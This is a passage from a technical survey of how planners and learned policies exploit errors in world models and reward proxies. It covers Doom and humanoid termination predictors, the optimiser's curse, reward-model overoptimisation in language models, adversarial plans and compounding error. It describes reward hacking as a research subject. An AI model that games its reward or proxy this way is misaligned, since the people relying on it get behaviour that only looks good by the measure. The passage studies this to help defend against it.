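| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | none | 210 ± 108 |

At 0.10, the model almost always generates the most likely next frame. Monsters don't fire at most steps, so the model never generates a shot, and no fireballs appear whatever the controller does. Almost any controller then scores close to the maximum, so the search can't tell good controllers from bad ones, and the one it selects does no better in the real game than random play. The high scores in this row come from the missing fireballs, so they reveal little about clever exploits.

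A higher temperature brings the fireballs back. It also makes the model's response to each movement less predictable, so a trick that relies on steering the memory precisely becomes unreliable. Dodging works under many different responses and in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived 1,092 steps, compared with 820 for the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time.

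At a temperature of 1.30, the imagined fireballs move so erratically that the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Skill at dodging then affects the score less, which makes it harder for the search to identify better controllers. The resulting controller only just solved the level, but its scores varied much less between episodes. Ha and Schmidhuber interpret this as a sign of a less risky strategy.

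The imagined and real scores agree most closely at a temperature of 1.30, where they differ by 21 steps, but the controller trained at 1.15 survives 339 steps longer in the real game. The smallest gap between imagined and real scores therefore doesn't identify the best policy. Choosing 1.15 also required tests in the real game, which is a problem for anyone who trains in imagination because real trials are dangerous. Since the table gives only one result per temperature, the differences between neighbouring rows may partly reflect chance.

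The predicted frames and the death signal both failed in this experiment, so it doesn't isolate the termination predictor. If the imagined room contains no fireballs, predicting survival is correct for that state. To separate the two errors, one could replay the controller's actions in the real game and give the predictor the real frames. If it then predicted the deaths, the fault would lie in the imagined frames.

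The two errors probably often occur together. Kwon and colleagues found that information about obstacles fades from imagined driving states over 15 steps. A termination predictor would therefore have less and less information from which to predict a crash, even if it were accurate on real states.

### Cut-offs and soft weights

The Doom model also shows that a planner can exploit the rule for turning a termination probability into an ending, even when the predictor makes no errors. With a cut-off at 50%, a risk of 5% per step never ends an imagined episode, so the cup robot's fast gait would score 100 instead of 16.8 even if the predictor correctly output 5%.

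Ha and Schmidhuber used the cut-off because they found it more stable than ending the episode at random with the predicted probability, since death is unlikely at any single step. The cut-off does little harm if the predictor is nearly certain just before each death, for example when a fireball is about to hit. It fails when the risk stays small at each step but adds up over many steps.

A planner can account for small risks of termination without ending rollouts at random if it multiplies each later reward by the probability that the episode is still running. Puppeteer, a humanoid controller introduced in *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024), uses this kind of weighting. It consists of two TD-MPC2 agents that control a simulated body with 56 joints. One plans movements from camera images, and the other works out how to move the joints. An episode ends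 after 500 steps or when any part of the body other than the feet touches the floor.

TD-MPC2 originally had no termination predictor, so Puppeteer adds one that takes the latent state and the action. During planning, the agent keeps a running weight on the rest of the plan, which shrinks with every predicted chance of termination and can't fall below zero. The paper's reason for this soft truncation is that termination predictions are noisy. Suppose the rest of a plan would add 50 to its score, and the predicted probability of termination varies between 45% and 55%. A hard cut-off at 50% would make that contribution jump between 50 and 0, while the soft weight keeps it between 27.5 and 22.5.

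Two other features of Puppeteer limit the effect of a bad termination predictor. The planner looks only three steps ahead, and the value function that estimates the return after that learns from real experience, with its actual terminations. If the predictor outputs a termination probability of 0.5% instead of 5% at each of the three steps, the weight on the final value rises from 0.857 to 0.985, an overestimate of 15%. In the infinite rollout of the fast gait, the same error quadrupled the score. A Dreamer-type agent has less protection, because its value function learns from imagined rollouts and their predicted terminations.

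The paper also reports that plain TD-MPC2 fell into highly unrealistic behaviour without the rule about touching the floor. The visual tasks reward only forward speed, so they rely on this rule to discourage such behaviour. A planner that gets around the termination predictor also avoids the rule. But the paper's ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, don't cover the termination predictor, so they don't show how much the soft weight helps.

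### Endings written by hand

In older benchmarks with simulated robots, researchers often didn't need to train a termination predictor. They knew the simulator's rule for ending an episode, such as a minimum torso height, so the program that generates imagined rollouts could check each predicted state against that rule.

A rule like this can misjudge hallucinated states even though it is correct for every real one. Suppose the robot counts as fallen if its knee touches the floor, and the world model predicts a knee that stops a centimetre above it. The rule detects no contact, so the episode continues and the robot keeps earning reward in a position it could never hold. Talvitie's handwritten reward function failed in the same way on malformed explosions.

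The rule also needs a model that predicts its inputs, such as heights and joint angles. If the model instead predicts a latent state from camera images, another network has to estimate the torso's height, and the planner can exploit that network's errors.

### Endings imposed by an observer

Sometimes nobody can write the rule down, because a person decides when to stop the agent. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, studied an agent whose observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, puts up with some bad behaviour and eventually ends the episode. Each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ has an unknown cost $c(s_t,a_t)$, and the episode ends at step $h$ with probability

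$$\rho_h = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} c(s_t,a_t) - b\big)\big)} ,$$

where $b$ sets the observer's initial patience. The risk depends on everything the agent has done so far. A predictor that looks only at the latest state would underrate the danger for a driver who has already annoyed the passenger many times.

The agent sees only when episodes end. Tennenholtz and colleagues train three networks to estimate the costs from stretches of past behaviour, each labelled by whether it ended in a termination. The agent takes the lowest of the three estimates and uses the resulting survival probability as its discount factor, so rewards that it will probably not survive to collect count for less.

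They tested the method on two versions of a driving game and on four small Atari-like games, with five training runs each. Removing the survival-based discount lowered the average score in all six tests, from 8.2 to 0.5 in *Breakout* and from 8.7 to 6.9 in the version of the driving game where the hidden cost came from collecting coins. When they used the average of the three cost estimates instead of the lowest, the score fell in four tests, stayed the same in one and rose slightly in the other.

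Taking the lowest of the networks' cost estimates is optimistic because, when they disagree, it assumes the observer objects as little as any of them predicts. This works because the agent trains in the real environment. If the estimate is too low, the agent tries the behaviour, the observer stops it, and the networks get another training example. A planner working in imagination gets no such correction, so using the lowest estimate would steer it towards the behaviour whose danger the networks underestimate most. That is a reason to use the highest estimate in such a planner, and some methods go further by artificially ending imagined episodes in unfamiliar regions.

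The driving test with human terminations has a related weakness, because the agent's "real" environment contained a learned termination predictor. Five people marked where they would have stopped the car, and Tennenholtz and colleagues trained a model on the resulting 512 examples and built it into the game as the observer. A policy that exploited this model would have earned a high score even if actual passengers would have stopped the car.

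### Measurements of termination error

Few studies measure how well world models predict episode endings. The clearest recent figures come from Gao and colleagues, who compared predicted and real endings in ScienceWorld throughout training. A world model they kept retraining on the agent's latest experience predicted 73–75% of the steps that ended an episode, compared with 49–52% for a model they trained once and left fixed.

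The same two models were much better at predicting ordinary steps than endings, so a good average score for next-state prediction can hide a poor termination predictor. Early in the comparison, the fixed model predicted the game's next message exactly 81% of the time but missed about half of the endings. Over training, its share of exact predictions dropped to 68%, while the share of endings it predicted barely changed. The retrained model predicted 84–86% of messages exactly and still missed a quarter of the endings.

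These figures cover only one-step predictions from real situations in one text game. They also leave out how often the models predicted an ending that didn't happen, which is the error that matters when each step carries a negative reward.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, provide more indirect evidence. Their world model looks for situations in which an already trained agent will fail, such as a parking layout that leads to a collision. Each rollout gets the score

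$$s = \sum_t S_{t-1}\,\hat d_t\,\hat y_t ,$$

where $S_{t-1}$ is the predicted chance that the episode has lasted until step $t$, $\hat d_t$ the predicted chance that it ends there, and $\hat y_t$ the predicted chance that the ending is a failure. The failure predictor learns only from the last step of each recorded episode, so its outputs at other steps have no training target. The termination probabilities are supposed to keep those outputs from counting. If the termination predictor wrongly expects an ending halfway through, the score depends on a failure prediction that training never checked.

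The method still beat the strongest earlier method at ranking rare failures above successes, by 97% on a parking test, 12% on humanoid balance and 39% on driving. The ranking combines the imagined states, the termination predictor and the failure predictor, so it doesn't show how accurate the predicted endings were. Xu and colleagues also run the most promising candidates in a simulator, so a falsely predicted failure wastes one simulator run, whereas a planner that relies on the predictions acts on a falsely predicted survival.

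## Why searching harder selects for prediction errors

An error in a predicted reward or continuation probability can mislead a planner only if the planner evaluates a plan that the error affects. Comparing more plans makes this more likely. Because the planner keeps the plan with the highest score, it also tends to keep one whose score is too high.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a world model may overrate or underrate a plan depending on which recordings it learned from, but its errors for each plan average zero across possible sets of recordings. If the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score, that score is still too high on average. It is at least as high as the score of the truly best plan, which on average equals that plan's true value. The expected winning score is therefore at least the true value of the best plan, and the chosen plan can't be worth more than that.

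Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest example, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. The estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85.

The overestimate grows with the number of plans compared. If all plans are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the winning score is too high by about 1.5σ among 10 plans, 2.5σ among 100 and 3.9σ among 10,000. If the cup robot compares 10,000 plans worth 50 points each and σ is 3, the winning plan has a predicted score of about 62 but actually earns 50.

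Real plans differ in value, so a plan can also win because it is good. If the true values are normal too, with standard deviation τ, the overestimate is multiplied by σ/√(σ² + τ²). When τ equals σ, this factor is 0.71, and the winner among 10,000 plans scores 2.7σ too high, but its true value is 2.7σ above the average plan's. Smith and Winkler's simulations, which they corrected in 2007, also show less disappointment when the true values are further apart.

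In this simple case, comparing more plans always raises the expected true value of the winner, even though the overestimate also grows. The curse alone therefore doesn't explain why searching harder would lead to worse plans on average.

More search can lower the real return when prediction errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose 99% of the robot's plans resemble its recordings, are worth 50, and have prediction errors with a standard deviation of 1. The other 1% are unfamiliar plans worth 45, with a standard deviation of 5. With 100 plans, an unfamiliar one scores highest about 7% of the time. This rises to 40% with 1,000 plans and 98% with 10,000. As the number of plans grows from 100 to 10,000, the average top score rises from about 53 to 58, while the average real return of the top-scoring plan falls from 49.7 to 45.1.

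### Correlated and heavy-tailed errors

An error that all plans share raises every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the overestimate due to selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. In practice, similar plans tend to share errors. For example, the reward predictor might overrate every plan that tilts the cup away from the camera. This leaves fewer independent errors than plans, which reduces the overestimate from a single round of random sampling. But a search that refines its best candidates can move into the overrated region, where further samples repeat the same error.

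Heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often than normally distributed errors do, are worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses a proxy reward equal to true utility plus an error, with a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies score arbitrarily well on this penalised objective but have about the same true utility as the starting policy. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, the best policy under the penalty does gain true utility. Limiting predicted rewards also helps. If the cup robot's predicted rewards can't exceed 1 and γ is 0.99, no plan can score above 100, although that is still twice the value of steady walking.

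*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general result. It defines a world model as exploitable if one policy is better than another according to the model but worse in the real environment, and proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies. The theorem establishes that such pairs exist, but how often a planner finds one depends on how it searches.

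### How planners find errors

Like Newt's planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM) repeatedly samples action sequences around the best ones so far. It can easily find a broad region of overrated plans, but it will miss a narrow one unless a sample happens to land there. Many versions execute the average of the best sequences, which can remove an advantage that depends on very precise actions.

Gradient ascent calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each action, then changes all the actions in the direction that raises the score. This is efficient when the model is accurate, but the gradient also points towards errors that raise the score. When a model has many inputs, tiny changes to them can have a large combined effect. Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs, and its output rises or falls by 0.01 per unit change in each. Random changes of ±0.01 to every input typically move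 the output by only 0.01, because most of the effects cancel. If every change has the sign that raises the output, the effects add up to 1. The gradient gives all of these signs, while random sampling would almost never find them all. *Adversarial examples*, such as images with barely visible changes that make a classifier confidently wrong, work in the same way.

Long policy training, as in Dreamer 4, mainly exploits prediction errors that recur across rollouts. The same policy has to act from many starting states, so an error in a single rollout has little effect on it. When an error raises the imagined return in thousands of rollouts, each update reinforces the actions that exploit it.

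### Adversarial plans

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019), Boney, Di Palo and colleagues described planning as an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In one example, the task was to raise a simulated chemical reactor's production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour by adjusting three valves. They learned a model of the reactor and used gradients to optimise the valve settings. The resulting plan changed the settings abruptly, and when they ran it, the pressure exceeded the 300 kPa limit.

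To address this, they penalised unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove noise from recorded stretches of states and actions. The network changes unfamiliar stretches much more than familiar ones, so the size of the change can serve as the penalty. On a simulated running cheetah, planning with Adam, a gradient method, failed completely without the penalty and earned an average return of 12,796 with it. CEM earned 10,955 without the penalty and 12,967 with it, but the results varied by about 3,000 around each average, so the gain for CEM is less certain. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, neither planner exploited the model. The reward function was known in all these experiments, so the errors came from the predicted states.

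Recent work on latent world models has found the same difference between the two kinds of planner. DINO-WM predicts how the features of a camera image will change, and its planner scores plans by the distance between the predicted final features and those of a goal image, instead of by a learned reward. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured this distance in both the model and a simulator for 50 maze problems. Gradient planning reduced the distance in the model but not in the simulator, while CEM reduced both and left almost no gap between them.

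Agrawal and colleagues suggest two explanations. Gradients may carry the plan into states that the training data don't cover, or the score may be so uneven that the search gets stuck where the model is wrong. They favour the second because retraining on the planner's own trajectories didn't close the gap, but adversarial training, which smooths the score, reduced it.

Gradients become even less reliable when a planner can adjust the imagined states as well as the actions. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, took states far from the goal and changed them slightly along the gradient. The model then predicted that the agent would reach the goal in a single step with an action of zero. Their planner, GRASP, therefore blocks the gradients through the states and keeps those through the actions. It also adds noise to the states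 and regularly checks the plan with a full rollout. In some tests this raised success by up to 10% with less than half the computing time. They also prove that blocking the state gradients can't be a complete solution, because any differentiable score that ignores them has some best plans that violate the model's dynamics, which is one reason GRASP still needs the full rollouts.

### Proxy reward against true reward

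The best-known measurements of how true reward changes under stronger optimisation come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimised responses against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning updates the model that writes them. In both cases, the gold reward rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves are

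$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold reward.

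If the errors had been independent and normal, as in the calculation with σ and τ, the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy score. It fell, so the errors either had a different distribution or depended on the gold reward.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agent's capability instead. They wrote nine imperfect reward functions for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Five led to policies with low true reward, and in four of those cases the true reward dropped suddenly as the agent's network grew. In one traffic task, the reward was average speed and the true goal was a short average commute. Small networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto a highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other traffic fast and left the car stuck.

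Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a policy with 6 billion parameters had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward as one with 1.2 billion. The two results may not conflict, because the studies compared different ranges of models. Pan and colleagues varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000, and their larger networks found new strategies. Gao and colleagues mainly compared two pretrained language models, which may both have already been able to find the proxy's errors.

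*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for language models also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, and that earlier work rarely studied how much optimisation a given dataset can support.

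These results show that a fixed proxy can be useful under moderate optimisation and harmful under stronger optimisation. A learned reward predictor carries the same risk. The formulas may not apply to world models, because a planner can exploit hallucinated states as well as errors in the reward model, whereas a language model's response is real text even if the reward model misjudges it. Pan and colleagues' experiments concern misspecified rewards, since their reward functions were handwritten and their agents did not use learned world models.

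### When more search helps and when it hurts

More search often improves real performance even when the score is unreliable. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), Zhang and Li tested DINO-WM and the related model JEPA-WM by executing the action sequences the models' planners considered. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target, JEPA-WM solved 12.5% of 144 problems when the planner chose one plan from 320 scored sequences, and 67.4% when it chose from 9,000. The larger search was much more likely to produce sequences that worked.

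But after the large search, choosing the top-scored sequence from the last round succeeded about as often as choosing one from that round at random. Earlier rounds had already removed the clearly bad sequences, and the score was less reliable at ranking those that remained. In terms of σ and τ, the search had reduced the differences in true value more than it had reduced the errors.

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the planner's current plan after every round to find the point at which further search does harm. On DINO-WM's Wall task, where the agent must reach a goal through a door, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of CEM. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. At round 10, an average of 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their real costs. By round 20,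 that share had dropped to 44%.

Wall is an unusually bad case, partly because of a mistake in the data. The stored positions change half as much as the positions in the images, so the model underestimates how far an action moves the agent, and the planner chooses actions that are too large. After Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 82%. On other tasks, success rates fell much less from their peak, from 68% to 64% for moving a cube and from 80% to 77% for a second navigation task.

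In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14–68% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. These figures probably overstate the harm, because they include problems that an earlier plan solved only by luck. The failures were hard to detect from the model's predictions, because the search had optimised the failing plans for predicted success.

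Tian and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small network to infer the total action between two consecutive states. The planner penalises a plan if its actions don't match what the network infers from the predicted states. The penalty raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, but it didn't significantly improve success for the six combinations that rarely lost solutions.

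No single search budget suits every model. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for smaller budgets that performed nearly as well as the standard one with replanning. The budgets selected for 16 pairs of models and tasks ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the standard one and averaged about 30%. Success was higher with the smaller budget in eight pairs, equal in four and lower in four. Most differences were only a few percentage points, so the results mainly show that much of the extra search was unnecessary.

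Older studies of MuZero are consistent with this. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that search was most useful during training and that shallow search was often enough. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that the learned model becomes less accurate for policies unlike those that collected its data. In most of its tests, guiding the search with the learned policy helped more with the learned model than with the true one, perhaps because it kept the search closer to behaviour in the training data.

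### What replanning can correct

An agent that replans after each real step can abandon a bad plan when the next observation differs from the prediction. In Zhang and Li's maze task, replanning raised JEPA-WM's success from 77.1% to 91.0% with the large search and from 61.8% to 89.6% with the small search. Replanning with the small search took less total search than making one large plan. Tian and colleagues found that CEM reached 88% on Wall with its second plan. The standard procedure also stopped each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorated.

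A single large search can solve more problems than several smaller searches with replanning, even when the total amount of search is the same. In Zhang and Li's Push-T experiment, the single search solved 70 of 144 problems, compared with 52 for the smaller searches with replanning.

A new observation corrects the agent's estimate of the current state, but the predictors keep their errors until they are retrained. If the reward predictor overrates a tilted cup, it will do so again at the next step, and the planner will keep the cup tilted. If the plan's first action makes the robot fall, the new observation comes too late to prevent it. Replanning can even make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues note that each new search usually starts from the previous solution, so the planner keeps exploiting the same model errors.

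## Why longer rollouts make wrong plans look better

A world model predicts the future one step at a time, using each predicted state as the input to the next prediction, so an early error affects every later step. Suppose the cup robot's model adds 1 mm of error to the cup's position at every step. If these errors add up, the predicted position is off by 50 mm after 50 steps. When the robot is starting to topple, existing errors also grow. If they grow by 5% per step, the total error is 13 mm after 10 steps and 209 mm after 50. In a stable motion that shrinks existing errors by 5% per step, the total never exceeds 20 mm.

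Researchers call this build-up *compounding error*. No real observations correct the rollout, and the error builds up faster as the rollout leaves the training data. The model is then predicting from states unlike any it learned from, so its error per step may rise from 1 mm to 5 mm.

Janner, Fu and colleagues showed the effect on a simulated one-legged hopper in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). They ran a sequence of 450 actions in the simulator, then rolled out the same actions 1,000 times in a learned model. In the simulator, the hopper's motion followed a regular wave. The model's predictions spread further apart as the rollouts went on, and the wave gradually became hard to recognise.

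The planner selects plans with high predicted scores, so it favors those that drift makes look better, even though drift can just as easily make a plan look worse. A longer rollout gives the planner more plans to choose from. With two possible actions per step, there are 32 five-step plans and over a million 20-step plans. A longer rollout also has more steps where an error can occur, and an early error changes more of the later rewards.

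### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's return in a model can differ from its real return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, restate it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward. Let $\delta$ be the largest transition error, meaning the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for the state and action where it does worst. With the effective horizon written as $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the real return $J$ and the return in the model $\hat J$ satisfy

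$$|J - \hat J| \le \varepsilon_R\, h + \gamma\,\delta\, h^2 .$$

The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, and the effect of transition errors grows with its square. A wrong transition can change all the reward still to come, which is worth up to about $h$, and the model can make such an error at each of about $h$ steps. If $\delta$ is 0.01 and the rewards are right, the bound is 0.9 points for a horizon of 10 steps, where the maximum return is 10. For 100 steps, it is 99 points out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

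Lobel and Parr found that the lemma overcounts. It adds another $\delta$ of misplaced probability at every step, so with $\delta = 0.02$ it has misplaced 200% of the probability after 100 steps. They instead track how much of the predicted distribution still agrees with the real one. At least a share $1-\delta$ of that agreement survives each step, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ is left after $t$ steps. This gives

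$$|J - \hat J| \le h - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} .$$

With a horizon of 100 steps and correct rewards, the new bound is 49.7 points for a transition error of 0.01, compared with 99 under the old bound. For an error of 0.02, the new bound is 66.4 points, while the old one is 198, twice the highest possible return.

No tighter bound is possible from the same information, because one simple case reaches it. In the first world, an agent earns 1 point per step forever. In the second, it earns slightly less per step and has a probability $\delta$ of falling into a state where it earns nothing. The cup robot fits this case, with the first world as its model and the second as the real world, because its termination predictor leaves out a 1% risk of falling at each step. That error raised the score of its fast gait from about 50 to 100, which is exactly the gap the bound allows.

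These bounds limit the difference between a single policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment. A planner uses the model to choose its policy, so it can both overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one that is best in the real environment. Lobel and Parr show that the loss from using the model's best policy is therefore at most twice the bound.

### Shorter horizons when data are scarce

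An agent can plan with a lower discount factor than the one that defines its task, usually to save computing time. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can also produce better policies for the original task when the agent plans in a model estimated from limited data.

They explain the gain as a reduction in overfitting. For fixed rewards, the set of policies that are optimal under at least one possible set of transitions depends on $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such policy unless rewards tie. The set never shrinks as $\gamma$ rises, and in a problem with 10 states and two actions, it eventually contains at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. A model built from few observations has partly random transitions, and with a long horizon, that randomness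 can determine which of many more policies looks optimal.

Jiang and colleagues generated random problems with a true discount factor of 0.99 and gave the planner the correct rewards, but transitions estimated from 2 to 20 samples of each action in each state. As they lengthened the planning horizon by raising the planning discount factor towards 0.99, the chosen policy's return in the learned model kept improving, but its real return improved at first and then fell.

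They then estimated the rewards as well, using 5 to 50 short recordings of random behaviour for each of 1,000 problems. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps in tasks with a horizon of 100. These problems probably favour short horizons more than most robot tasks do, because their random transitions soon erase the effect of an action. A robot that gets no reward until it has crossed a kitchen, for example, must plan more than three steps ahead.

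The effect also appeared when the model was accurate but the search was incomplete. On RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, Jiang and colleagues used UCT, a tree search that estimates the value of each action from sampled trajectories. The planner always earned the most reward at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of trajectories rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

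Their theory describes this trade-off with a bound on the planning loss. Write $h$ for the planning horizon, $h_{\text{task}}$ for the task's horizon, $n$ for the number of samples of each action in each state, and $|\Pi|$ for the number of policies that could be optimal. With rewards between 0 and 1, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the loss is, with probability $1-q$, at most

$$(h_{\text{task}} - h) + 2h^2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{q}} .$$

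The first term of the bound is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. More data shrinks the second term, which makes a longer horizon worthwhile. But the bound is too loose for choosing a horizon. With 10 states, two actions, 50 samples of each state-action pair and 95% confidence, it is smallest at $\gamma = 0$, which means ignoring all future rewards. Jiang and colleagues had more success with cross-validation. They estimated a model from part of the data, planned in it with several discount factors, and tested the resulting policies in a model estimated from the rest. The selected discount factor did nearly as well as the best fixed one at every amount of data.

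A single horizon for the whole task is also a compromise, since a model can be accurate on the open floor and poor near the sink. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) introduced a method that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where less accumulates. It learned policies more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

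### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues' model-based policy optimization (MBPO) keeps the task's discount factor but shortens the rollouts. It repeatedly picks a random state from the agent's real experience, runs the current policy in the model for $k$ steps from that state, and trains the policy on the resulting transitions. A task can then last 1,000 steps even though no imagined rollout exceeds 15. A learned value function must estimate the reward after the last imagined step, which adds its own errors.

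On the hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from one step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. The model was still accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but training on them gave worse results than using short ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively. On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that SAC, a strong model-free method, reached in 3 million.

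Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation. The trained hopper policy's returns in the model and in the simulator were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Berger and colleagues found the opposite bias in Dreamer's 50-step rollouts. Rollout length may explain part of the difference, but the agents differ in other ways. MBPO used several models at once, and Janner and colleagues credit this, combined with short rollouts, with preventing exploitation.

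Janner and colleagues first derived a bound for $k$-step rollouts by assuming that the model's error rises by twice the size of any policy change. Under that assumption, the best choice is always $k = 0$, which means never using the model. When they measured the error of trained models, it rose more slowly, especially for models trained on more data. They therefore derived another bound that uses the model's error under the new policy directly.

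Under that version of the bound, the best rollout length is at least one imagined step whenever the model's error, $\epsilon_m$, is smaller than the change in the policy, $\epsilon_\pi$. A longer rollout reduces the agent's dependence on states that the old policy visited, but adds model error at every step. If the model's error is half the change in the policy and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the best length under the bound is 69 steps. Much shorter rollouts worked better in the hopper experiments, so here too the bound is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing the rollout length.

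### When small prediction errors are large errors

Compounding error has given world models a poor reputation compared with *model-free* methods, which learn a policy or value function from experience without predicting future states. Nan Jiang, the first author of the 2015 study, disputes the usual explanation in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Jiang points out that the simulation lemma compares well with the theory of model-free learning. Under the lemma, a model's error grows in proportion to the horizon when measured as a share of the highest possible return. (In points it grows with the square of the horizon, because the highest possible return grows too.) Measured as a share, error grows at least that fast for almost every method that learns from single transitions, and the error bounds for popular model-free methods often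 grow with the square of the horizon.

Jiang suggests that the problem is the error at each step. The lemma requires a small transition error, measured in probability, but most world models in deep reinforcement learning are trained to predict one next state and minimise its distance from the real one. If the model predicts a cup hovering a centimetre from the robot's hand, the distance is small. But the model has put all its probability on a state that never occurs, so its transition error is 1, the largest possible. Talvitie's malformed explosion is an error of this kind.

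A small distance is good enough if nearby states have similar values. A centimetre hardly matters to a robot crossing an open floor, but at the edge of a table it can make the difference between a cup staying up and falling. Jiang offers this smoothness as a plausible reason why models trained on distances work at all. He presents the whole account as one possible explanation, without new experiments.

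Some agents, such as MuZero, train their model to predict rewards over several steps rather than observations. Jiang constructed a case in which this fails. An environment offers the actions left and right for $H$ steps and gives 1 point if the last action is left and 0 if it is right. A wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it gives 100 points for choosing right at every step. In random play over 20 steps, only about one in a million recordings contains that sequence, so the data almost never contradict the model. A planner using this model would choose right at every step, expecting 100 points, and receive 0.

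The data in this case cover every real state and action well, so a model trained to predict the probabilities of the next states would learn the environment correctly. A model trained to predict only rewards needs data that cover whole sequences of actions, and the number of sequences doubles with each step. Jiang shows that in environments with randomness, the reward-prediction loss can also be lower for a wrong model than for the true one, no matter how much data there is.

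Predicting latent states has a different weakness, because the network that defines the states can make them easy to predict by discarding information. *VPFlow* (2026), a study of agents that learn to reach goals from recordings, compared a model trained to predict values with one trained to predict latent states. The version with the lower state-prediction error planned worse. On a task in which a robot moves a cube, the error fell almost to zero because the latent state had become trivially predictable, and the agent never reached the goal. The tested architecture lacks the safeguards that other latent models use against this collapse, so the result applies less directly to them.

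### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

The simulation lemma limits the size of an error in a policy's predicted return, but an error misleads a planner only if it changes how policies rank. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore defines exploitation as a reversed ranking of two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi).$$

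The definition copies one for reward functions from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). They call a true reward and a proxy *hackable* if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random, because it can then create ties but never reverses an order.

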